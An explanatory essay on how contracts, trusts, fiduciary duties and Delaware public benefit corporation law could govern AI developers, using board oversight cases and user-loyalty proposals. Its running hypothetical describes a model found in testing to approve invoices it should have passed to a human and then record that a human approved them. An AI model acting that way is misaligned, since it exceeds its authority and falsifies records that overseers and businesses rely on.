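# Fiduciary duties, trusts and contracts as means of governing AI developers

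## How contracts, trusts and fiduciary duties work

Private law covers the claims that individuals and private bodies have on each other and the duties that go with those claims, roughly as Goldberg (2012) defines it in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a Harvard Law Review symposium. A customer who sues a builder over a leaking roof uses private law, and so does a shareholder who sues a director. Three of its devices, the contract, the trust and the fiduciary duty, are used, or have been proposed, for governing AI developers. Developers are the companies that train foundation models (large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks) and decide how to change and release them. OpenAI already has a nonprofit parent under charity law, Anthropic has a trust with a say in choosing its directors, and almost anyone who uses a chatbot has agreed to terms of service.

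Regulation and criminal law belong to public law, which governs dealings between the state and everyone else. In practice, public and private law differ mostly in who starts the case. If a company sells a dangerous heater, a regulator may ban it and a prosecutor may charge the managers, and neither needs the buyer's permission. The buyer's own lawsuit falls under private law, so the buyer decides whether to bring it, what to settle for and when to drop it. Some American academics reject the distinction because state courts enforce contracts too. Goldberg and Smith, in *Private Law*, reply that contract law is private because the parties create obligations to each other, and because a breach gives the injured party a right to sue. Some arrangements don't fit neatly into either category. The most important one for AI is that a state attorney general, a public officer, supervises charities.

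Much of the interest in using contracts, trusts and fiduciary duties to govern AI developers comes from the weakness of the alternatives. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the development and release of foundation models as "subject to anemic ex ante regulation", meaning weak rules that apply before any harm. On this account, governing developers is for now left largely to tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly injure them. Tort is also private law, but a tort claim usually begins with an injury. A contract, trust or fiduciary relationship exists beforehand, because somebody set it up or took on a role, so it can at least in principle influence decisions before they are made.

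### The three devices

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Contract Law* shortens this to "a legally enforceable promise", and its examples show that a contract needs little formality. A customer who orders a turkey sandwich to go at a delicatessen has made a contract and owes the price once the sandwich is ready, even though nobody discussed terms. Courts interpret the words as a reasonable listener would. A vice president of a firm that made punchboards, a gambling device, told a state commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one, and the audience laughed. When a bartender who had two crooked boards asked for the money, the firm replied that the offer was a joke. The court sided with the bartender. Each party must normally give something in return for what it gets. Under the rule of privity, a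 contract binds and gives rights to only the people who made it, with some exceptions.

In a trust, a settlor usually hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for a beneficiary. *Fiduciary Duties to Shareholders, Partners, and Members* gives the standard example of a young child who inherits substantial assets, which a trustee manages until the child comes of age. The child has rights against the trustee despite having promised and paid nothing. Such rights are the main thing a trust offers that a contract ordinarily does not. Almost anything a person can own can be trust property, including shares in an AI company. Charitable trusts, and the non-charitable purpose trusts that some states' statutes allow, serve a purpose instead of a person.

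A fiduciary duty is the duty of someone who holds power over another's affairs to use that power in the other's interest. It has two parts, loyalty and care. The teaching text *Fiduciary* explains loyalty as acting in the beneficiary's interests without subordinating them to anyone else's, and care as making reasonable and diligent efforts to advance them. A financial adviser who manages a retired teacher's savings would breach the duty of loyalty by steering her into a fund because it pays the adviser a hidden commission, and the duty of care by putting her money in a fund the adviser never looked into.

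Trustees, company directors, lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries because of their roles. A court can also find a fiduciary relationship outside such roles, based on the facts of the case. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, list the sort of facts that count: someone cultivates a relationship of trust, claims expertise, and gives advice to a person who relies on it and trusts the adviser completely.

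The teacher could not easily protect herself with a contract alone. She would have to foresee every trade the adviser might make, and she hired an adviser because she cannot judge trades. Benthall and Shekman give two explanations for why the law adds duties in this situation. The more common one is that the person who hands over power is vulnerable. The other, from the law-and-economics scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, is that loyalty and care are the terms both sides would have agreed on if negotiating everything had taken no time or money. The difference matters in practice because, if fiduciary duties are only unwritten contract terms, it is hard to see why a company should not remove them by contract.

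### Rules that parties can and cannot change

How far a company can do that depends on which rules are mandatory and which are defaults that the parties can override. Much of contract law consists of defaults, but some rules are mandatory. For example, no court will enforce a promise to commit a crime for money, and a minor can usually back out of a deal with an adult.

Trust law varies by state. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic incorporated, gives the people who write trust documents wide freedom. Under the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*, those documents may "expand, restrict, eliminate, or otherwise vary" the general law of trusts, including the trustee's duties and standard of care. The limit is that they cannot excuse a trustee's wilful misconduct, which is defined narrowly as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious, or that aims to defraud or to gain an unconscionable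 advantage. The definition excludes negligence and recklessness. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Default and mandatory rules* allow less freedom. A Massachusetts trustee must act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests, and no clause can change that or take away the court's power to intervene where justice requires it.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. Since August 2022, a charter can also protect senior officers such as the chief executive, on narrower terms. The charter protects them only against damages, and a court can still issue an injunction, according to the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*.

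An outsider can therefore learn rather little from the words "trust" and "fiduciary" alone. The trustees of two Delaware trusts with the same stated purpose can have very different duties, and an outsider would have to read the trust documents to find out what those duties are.

### What a court can order

The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, meant to put the injured party where performance would have put it. *Remedies*, a casebook chapter, reprints rules and worked illustrations from the Restatement of Contracts, the leading American summary of the rules. In one illustration, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, at a cost to the builder of $90,000. If the owner cancels before any work or payment, the builder can claim the lost profit of $10,000. If the owner cancels after the builder has spent $60,000, with nothing paid and nothing to salvage, the builder can claim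 $70,000, which is the price less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend.

Another example is less encouraging for the use of contracts to promote safety. A landowner pays a neighbour to drill a well on the neighbour's land, hoping to learn that there is oil under both properties. The neighbour clearly breaches the contract by refusing to drill. Other exploration then proves that the region has no oil, so the landowner's claim for the lost benefit of the bargain is worth nothing. Much the same would apply to a developer that promised a customer a safety test and skipped it. If the model happened to work well, the customer could claim little beyond, perhaps, the price of the test.

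An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. For AI, it is often the most useful remedy because a court can grant it before the harm occurs. In contract cases, judges generally grant one only when money would not be an adequate substitute. Requests for injunctions against trustees are more routine. The Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee* applies to a breach of trust that "has occurred or may occur", and a court may compel trustees to perform their duties or forbid a breach they are about to commit.

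A trustee who commits a breach may also have to give up the profit from it, and the beneficiary can claim that profit even if the trust lost nothing. A company might break a promise if it earned far more by doing so than it had to pay in damages for a customer's small loss. It has much less reason to break a duty if a court can also take the profit.

A court can also remove the trustee. In Delaware, the settlor, a beneficiary or another office-holder of the trust can ask the court to do this. They do not always have to prove a breach, because the grounds in the Delaware Code include being unfit or unwilling to do the job.

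### Where a developer makes its decisions

Contracts, trusts and fiduciary duties would have to influence AI developers' decisions at three stages. Development covers the choice of data, training and testing. Adjustment covers fine-tuning (further training for a narrower job), updates and the withdrawal of a model. Deployment covers the release, who gets access and which uses the developer permits. These stages don't always happen in this order, because developers keep updating models that are already on the market.

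The law firm ZwillGen notes that a developer might build in optimization targets or training incentives that shape a system's recommendations long before any client interaction. Yet private law offers the least control during development. Often no customer has signed anything about the new model and no user relies on it, so the people with legal claims on the developer are mainly its investors and perhaps its staff. At deployment, the developer enters more contracts, some with users and others with deployers, the businesses that build the model into their own products. Later adjustments are difficult for another reason, which is that many people may by then depend on a model that the developer can alter or switch off overnight.

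At each point, four questions bring out what a device can do:

1. Who is bound?
2. To whom?
3. Who can sue?
4. What can a court order?

The second and third questions can have different answers. The trustees of a charity hold its property for the public's benefit, but an ordinary member of the public usually has no standing, the legal right to bring a claim.

### A defective model, a week before release

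Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next Monday. Its testers have found that when the model has access to a firm's payment system, it sometimes approves invoices it should have passed to a human, and then records that a human approved them. The managers want to release on time and fix the fault in a later update. One customer sells bookkeeping software to small shops and will build the model into its product on the day of release.

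The developer is bound by whatever it promised in its contract with the bookkeeping company. If it promised to disclose serious defects, or to hold back any model that failed a named test, then releasing the model without saying anything would be a breach and the company could sue. A court would most likely award money for losses that the company could prove, and on Monday morning there are none. The company could ask for an injunction before the release, but only if it knew about the defect, and the test results are internal to the developer. The developer may well have made no such promise. Standard consumer terms for AI products generally assume no fiduciary duties and place the risk of relying on the output on the user, according to *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for evaluating AI agents. The shops are in an even weaker position because their contract is with the bookkeeping company,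 and they cannot enforce the developer's promises unless the developer and the bookkeeping company meant those promises to benefit them.

The story changes if a trust holds shares with the power to elect most of the developer's directors, and its stated purpose is the safe development of AI. The people bound are now the trustees. They could threaten to replace the board, and if the trust document gives them clear duties, doing nothing after learning of the defect might be a breach. In Delaware, the settlor and anyone the settlor has designated can sue to enforce this kind of trust. A court could order the trustees to do their duty, or could remove them. It could not so easily order the developer to hold back the model in that lawsuit, because the developer is not the trustee. To affect the release, the trustees would have to replace the board or pressure it into acting, and a week is not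 long for that.

The directors owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder could sue, normally on the company's behalf, and argue that the board ignored a warning that put the business in danger. If the charter contains the protective clause that Delaware allows, directors who were merely careless would owe no damages, although a court could still forbid the release. The clause would not protect directors who knew that the release was illegal. The larger difficulty is that these duties protect the company and its shareholders rather than outsiders. A board that studies the test results, takes advice and honestly concludes that releasing on time is best for the company has probably met its legal duties, whatever then happens to the shops. This changes somewhat in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests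 of the people the company affects.

Lawyers disagree about whether the developer owes a fiduciary duty to the users themselves. ZwillGen's view is that the developer has no inherent fiduciary relationship with them today, and that when a firm such as a wealth manager or law practice deploys the model, only that firm owes the duty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that what developers undertake to do for users, and users' reliance on it, already meet the test courts apply to the facts of each case. If a court accepted that argument, a user could sue over the defect without pointing to a contractual promise, and could ask for an injunction and the developer's profits. Even then, a shopkeeper who uses the model only through another company's bookkeeping software would have a harder case than someone who talks to it every day in the developer's own app.

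## What directors of AI companies owe, and to whom

Directors deciding whether to release the invoice-approving model owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. Under the duty of loyalty, for example, a director who owns part of a chip supplier may not steer the developer's orders there for personal profit. Directors should also read the model's test results before voting, as part of their duty of care.

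Neither duty requires the board to be right. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) calls the rule a "bedrock doctrine". A judge who would have held the model back cannot overrule the board for that reason. The usual justification is that judges know less about the business than directors do, and that directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

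A shareholder can overcome the rule by attacking the directors' motives or their preparation, but both are difficult. Delaware amended its law on conflicts of interest in 2025. A transaction is now generally safe if disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Directors seldom pay for poor preparation, because companies customarily adopt a charter clause that exempts them from damages for carelessness. Shareholders are therefore left with claims of bad faith, which is also the basis of the duty to oversee the company's main risks.

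### The duty to oversee

Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) sets out the two ways to breach it. Either the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge who decided Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

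That was a fair description for two decades, until the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand, a case about an ice cream maker whose products gave customers listeria, killing three. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, and that directors never received warnings that had reached managers. The court held that if these allegations were true, the board had not made a good-faith effort to oversee the risk most central to the business.

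In the Boeing case, the court applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. At that stage the court had to take the shareholders' allegations as true. No board committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety. After the first crash, the board's first call about it was optional, and the audit committee discussed the crash only for parts of five-minute slots, mostly in terms of supply chains and legal issues. In February 2019 the board decided to delay its investigation. It first spent substantial time on the plane's safety, about two and a quarter hours, at the end of April, after the second crash and after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had grounded the fleet.

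Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that named safety as an "enduring value" and to the board's updates on FAA certification. The Delaware Court of Chancery gave little weight to either, since the board had followed certification mainly to track production and revenue. The court let the main claim against the directors go ahead but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a complaint about the chief executive's exit pay. The board agreed to settle for $237.5 million before a verdict, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

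### If a board ignored evidence of a dangerous model

An AI company's directors could be liable on the same grounds, but a shareholder would have a lot to prove. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it, even when its own members would be the defendants. To sue on the company's behalf without asking the board first, the shareholder must plead specific facts that cast doubt on whether the directors could consider the matter impartially. In the Boeing case, the shareholders argued that nine of the twelve directors could not be impartial because they faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

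All this comes before a plaintiff can normally demand the other side's documents, so shareholders rely on a separate right in Delaware law to ask for the company's books and records. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded that directors should document their safety oversight in a form they can hand over. In both Marchand and Boeing, the judges drew conclusions from what the board minutes left out.

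In the invoice model example, if the directors had no committee, no regular safety reports and no discussion of testing, the case would look much like Boeing. If the testers' report reached the directors and they set it aside without discussion, the shareholder could argue that they consciously ignored a warning, and an email showing that a director had understood the report would greatly strengthen that argument. But if the directors read the report, heard from the head of testing, and voted to release the model and fix it later, the business judgment rule would protect them, even if the model went on to drain the accounts of a thousand shops. A developer with a safety team and a written testing policy will probably be able to show that its directors followed a similar process.

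A further difficulty is that food and aircraft are heavily regulated, and the court in Boeing noted that airplane safety was "mission critical" and "externally regulated". The directors of an AI developer could argue that where no rule required a test, skipping it was an ordinary business risk. A shareholder could reply that the court also stressed the safety of widely used consumer products and refused to treat mere compliance with FAA rules as enough. The question looks open, and each new statute requiring testing or incident reports would strengthen the shareholder's argument.

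The damages depend on what the company lost. By 2020, Boeing estimated that the crashes had cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. If an AI developer's model hurts mainly strangers, and few of them can recover anything from the developer, the company may lose very little and its directors would have little to repay.

### Harm to people outside the company

Any money the directors paid would go to the company, not the shops. The shops themselves could not sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors owed them no such duty.

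James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued on different grounds that directors' duties cover harm to outsiders. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that invest across the whole market. Their returns depend on the wider economy, so he argued that directors who damage the economy to enrich Meta are failing their own shareholders. His complaint cited press reports of internal research that linked heavier Instagram use to worse body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. It also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

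Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. He considered this so basic that no Delaware judge had felt the need to state it. He did not deny that a company can profit by pushing costs onto others, but he compared the problem to pollution, for which the law has other tools, such as regulation and taxes. He was sceptical of McRitchie's alternative, but added that a company could adopt it by rewriting its directors' duties in its charter.

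McRitchie's argument fits AI rather well. A pension fund with shares in every large company could lose far more from a model that disrupts banks and hospitals than it gains from its stake in the developer. Under the ruling, the developer's directors have no duty to consider that loss. The business judgment rule will protect them if they choose to be cautious and can connect their caution to the company's long-term value, but the pension fund cannot force them to be cautious.

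### The public benefit corporation, clause by clause

Since 2013, Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that want their directors to consider more than shareholders. Anthropic uses this form, as does OpenAI's for-profit company. The rules are short and appear in full in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on any category of people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, which leaves its board plenty of room to interpret it.

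The board's central duty, under section 365(a), is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute doesn't rank the three. A board that gives safety a great deal of weight complies, but one that gives it some weight and still releases the model very likely complies too.

Section 365(b) then protects directors from most of the liability for getting the balance wrong. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The invoice model affects the shops, so the board must weigh their interests, but the shops cannot sue if the board fails to do so. Directors meet their duties to shareholders and the company if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary,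 sound judgment would approve", a description that fits very few decisions.

Section 365(c) adds two more protections for directors. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, although a director with very valuable shares might seem to have one. And if there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the clause that frees directors from damages, unless the charter says it does. A developer that wanted outsiders to take its mission seriously could add that provision to its charter.

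Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty. If its shares trade on a national exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. To sue a private developer worth $100 billion, shareholders would need $2 billion of stock, but once it listed they would need only $2 million. Anthropic was planning a listing in November 2026, so this hurdle may soon matter much less in its case. As worded, the limit covers only suits about balancing, so a small shareholder could still bring an oversight claim like the one in Boeing.

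Shareholders also need to know how the board struck the balance. Section 366 entitles them to a statement at least every two years on the company's progress, measured by standards the board chooses. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first Delaware ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation running short of cash, accepted a rescue from two existing investors that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, saying the committee of independent directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

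Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cook held that the rule does not fit a board that has to balance three interests. He applied section 365(b) and dismissed the case. The shareholders had complained only about the money, not about the rest of the balancing. Greco and Guarnera note that he left open whether a court might review such sales more closely by asking if the board's balance fell outside the range of reasonableness. It is not yet known how a court would treat the opposite complaint, that a board had neglected the mission for money.

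Being a public benefit corporation makes the clearest difference to directors' duties in a sale of control. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square", refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, the board could have weighed the effect on public debate and turned him down. The board of an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation could likewise refuse a rich buyer that planned to close its safety team.

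The board could also accept, and that would probably be lawful too. Being a public benefit corporation helps well-meaning directors defend their decisions against shareholders, but it gives almost nobody a way to challenge directors who stop meaning well. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The few listed companies of this type, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is little experience to go on.

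A company can accept stricter obligations than the statute imposes. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said in Delaware News (2025) that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", a stricter requirement than a duty to balance.

### Nevada, and what became of xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, chose Nevada's version of the benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada requires a yearly outside assessment of the company's social and environmental impact and a published report. These reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's, which require a statement every two years, to shareholders only. But the purpose xAI adopted, "a material positive impact on society and the environment", was much vaguer and did not mention safe AI.

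According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI started as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation that April, and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation as late as May 2025, so an outsider who relied on that description would have been wrong about its status for a year.

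Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and listed on the stock market on June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). By most accounts, xAI continued as a SpaceX subsidiary. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion without an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair, and that corporate lawyers called it a "fiduciary stress test". The concern was loyalty, because Musk was on both sides of the deal. SpaceX is not a Delaware company, but The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (2026) argues that even in the business courts of Texas, a board that appears to defer to a controlling shareholder may lose the protection of the business judgment rule. That would help SpaceX's investors but would not protect the public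 benefit that xAI had once promised.

Delaware law would not have made it much harder for xAI to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. The current subchapter requires no special vote, so a company can drop the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting shares approves. The people who control those shares can therefore remove the mission from the charter if they lose interest in it.

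### The argument that these structures drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that they will lose interest. The idea comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were thinking of companies with many small shareholders. A bidder might offer a high price for such a company and plan to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes the plan may still take the money, knowing that a few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bid to go through. Directors foresee this and start polluting first, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

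The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders, but that stronger pressure came from their engineers and suppliers of computing power. AI companies need scarce engineers and vast amounts of computing power, and they pay for both partly in equity. The chapter calls these engineers and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do, but can also cripple the company by leaving.

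The chapter's main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board, which had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. A few months later, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The board had acted within its legal powers, and according to the chapter, organising OpenAI as a public benefit corporation probably would not have changed the result.

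Drift of the original kind has become somewhat less likely since then, because after Drakes Landing the directors of a public benefit corporation can no longer say that the law obliges them to sell to the highest bidder. That doesn't answer the point about employees and suppliers. A better reply is that employees care about more than their equity. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors whose own proposal comes below, recall that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, and that the leaders of OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems resigned in May 2024. Engineers who can force a board to rehire a chief executive could also, in principle, force it to delay a model. The chapter admits that it "can only speculate" that OpenAI's board misread the power of employees and Microsoft, and a single crisis is weak evidence for a general rule.

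The strongest counterexample is probably OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, in which the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated over the company's structure despite holding no equity. They could do so because a charity controlled the company. Anthropic has no such charity and relies on a trust that uses special shares to elect most of the board.

The chapter suggests some remedies. A developer could pay staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. It could also take on debt that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or debt that converts into shares if it doesn't, diluting the other shareholders. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, and that a board drifting from the mission could change the measure. Shares that vest in three years also won't restrain someone whose work becomes dangerous only after ten, and few investors want to lend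 on such terms. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

### A compulsory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies had the ordinary problems of boards despite their unusual structures. They want states to require by law that every AI startup have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are all experts in the field. The committee would commission regular safety audits, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and hold managers to it. They base the proposal on the audit committees of listed companies. They accept that it would cost startups money they would rather spend on building models.

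The proposal fits the oversight cases well. The judges in both Marchand and Boeing listed the lack of a committee as the first failing. A committee of experts would routinely receive the test results on the invoice model, and its minutes would show what the directors knew. If the directors then did nothing, a shareholder could much more easily prove that they had knowingly ignored the danger.

But a committee can also protect a careless board, because once it exists, nobody can say that the directors "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that its list of failings was not a prescription, and Boeing's later conduct suggests why. In April 2019 the board created a committee on airplane policies. The committee held eighteen fact-finding sessions with experts, but more than half of them had only one director present.

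The committee would also have modest powers. As Fan and Nguyen describe it, the committee makes recommendations and the full board decides, owing the same duties to the same shareholders as before. A company generally follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, so a rule that only Delaware adopted would not apply to xAI, which began as a Nevada company and now belongs to a company incorporated outside Delaware. For the requirement to work, Congress or many states at once would have to adopt it.

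## A duty of loyalty to the people who use AI systems

The directors of an AI developer owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the people who use its models. Users would have a claim of their own if the developer, or the business that built the model into an app, owed them a fiduciary duty. Loyalty is the part of that duty they would need most, because a model can work exactly as its maker intended and still favour the company. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) points out that product liability law deals with defects and injuries, and that a safe product can still sacrifice the user's interest to profit.

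### When a court finds a fiduciary relationship

Chatbot developers are not among those who automatically owe fiduciary duties, so a user would have to prove from the facts that the relationship is fiduciary. In outline, the company must have discretion over something important to the user. It must have undertaken, in words or by conduct, to use that discretion in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably have relied on it to do so. Discretion alone isn't enough, since *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* notes that employers have a great deal of power over their employees' lives without being their fiduciaries.

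Most people who use a chatbot today would probably fail the test. Someone who asks for a recipe in grams instead of cups has given the company no real power over his affairs, and the company has undertaken very little. More is at stake if he asks about a pain in his chest, but the companies behind the leading chatbots warn users in their terms not to rely on the chatbots for professional advice, so a court might well call his reliance unreasonable. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes the law professor Nita Farahany as saying that your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you and ChatGPT doesn't.

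A duty of loyalty could also come from the law of agency, under which a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, as an estate agent does, becomes a fiduciary. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that agency law will help users of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The company behind the program is unlikely to be one either, because users don't directly control what the company does.

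*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* is more optimistic about the first route. It argues that a developer can give the undertaking by designing an assistant to show concern for users and invite them to depend on it. The undertaking is stronger if the product is for companionship or sensitive advice, if it draws out personal information, and if the developer intends long-term use. On this view, even a general-purpose assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and given it many personal details.

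That conclusion may be premature. A good hotel receptionist is attentive and remembers what guests like, but nobody thinks this makes the hotel their fiduciary. The argument looks much stronger for an app that its maker advertises as a therapist or a financial coach, because the company has come close to openly making the required promise.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries predates current chatbots. According to TeachPrivacy, Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online service providers already had a fiduciary relationship with their users, and Solove argued in 2004 that companies holding personal data should have one. The best-known version came from the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who called these companies "information fiduciaries" and wanted them to owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality.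 Balkin also supported the idea because the First Amendment limits how far the state can regulate what companies do with information, and he argued that it allows more regulation of those in a position of trust.

Bills using fiduciary principles appeared in Congress and in the legislatures of Massachusetts and New York in 2021 and 2022, but the general proposal never became law in the United States. The European Union did pass a law for one narrow group, data intermediaries, which help people control who uses their data. According to Benthall and Shekman, the Data Governance Act requires these intermediaries to act in those people's best interests and to use the data only for that service.

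In the Harvard Law Review in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen published the most influential criticism of the proposal. They argued that it would give directors conflicting duties. A social network's directors owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay on the site and see more advertisements. A duty of loyalty to users might require the company to give up much of that income, but the duty would mean very little if shareholders came first whenever the two groups' interests conflicted.

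The usual reply to the concern that a duty to users would conflict with duties to shareholders is that directors have no duty to earn money illegally. If the law required loyalty to users, complying with it would not wrong shareholders, just as paying taxes does not. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

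This answers the legal side of the objection fairly well, but the commercial side is harder. A clinic can earn money by treating its patients properly, whereas a free service funded by advertising earns more by holding people's attention. AI companies could once say that they sold subscriptions instead. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks these were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

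In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks explains the failure differently. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of power and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and he thinks social networks had none of these. A person scrolling through a feed hasn't asked the company to do anything in particular, whereas someone who gives an AI agent a credit card and tells it to book a flight has. Marks therefore thinks the old idea fits AI advisers and companions better than it fitted the platforms it was meant for.

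### Who would owe the duty

The proposals of 2026 disagree about which company would owe the duty. Marks places AI systems on a spectrum according to how they present themselves. At one end are systems that companies market in roles fiduciaries traditionally fill, such as doctor or adviser. At the other are general tools to which users attribute authority the product never claimed. A court would look at the marketing, the design, what the system says about itself in conversation and how people rely on it. The system's words can therefore help create the duty, but the deployer owes it. The duty covers only what the system undertook to do, so the deployer of a "doctor bot" does not take on everything a doctor owes.

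Genasci Smith and colleagues would hold both the developer and the deployer responsible, but only while an agent under their control is carrying out a task that a user has delegated to it. They take this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on pensions and other workplace benefits. Under ERISA, a company that serves a pension plan is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions, such as exercising discretion over the plan's money. Their proposal would start with healthcare and finance, so it might not cover shopping agents at first.

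Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, focuses more on conversation than on delegated tasks. He argues that companies take on responsibilities when they design chatbots to behave like human advisers, and he would apply the standard to both the designers and the deployers of these chatbots. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* divides the duties according to control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever monitors and updates the system owes care and good faith in doing so. The paper doesn't extend its argument to models that people download and run themselves.

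The choice affects whether a developer owes users a duty. Suppose a start-up builds a "money coach" on another company's model. Marks would hold the start-up responsible, but the developer that trained the model would owe the user nothing unless it was also a deployer. OpenAI would owe ChatGPT's users a duty under his scheme because it both trains the model and runs the app. Under the Stanford proposal, the developer of the coach's model could also owe duties to the coach's users once the coach began moving their money.

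### What loyalty would rule out in training and design

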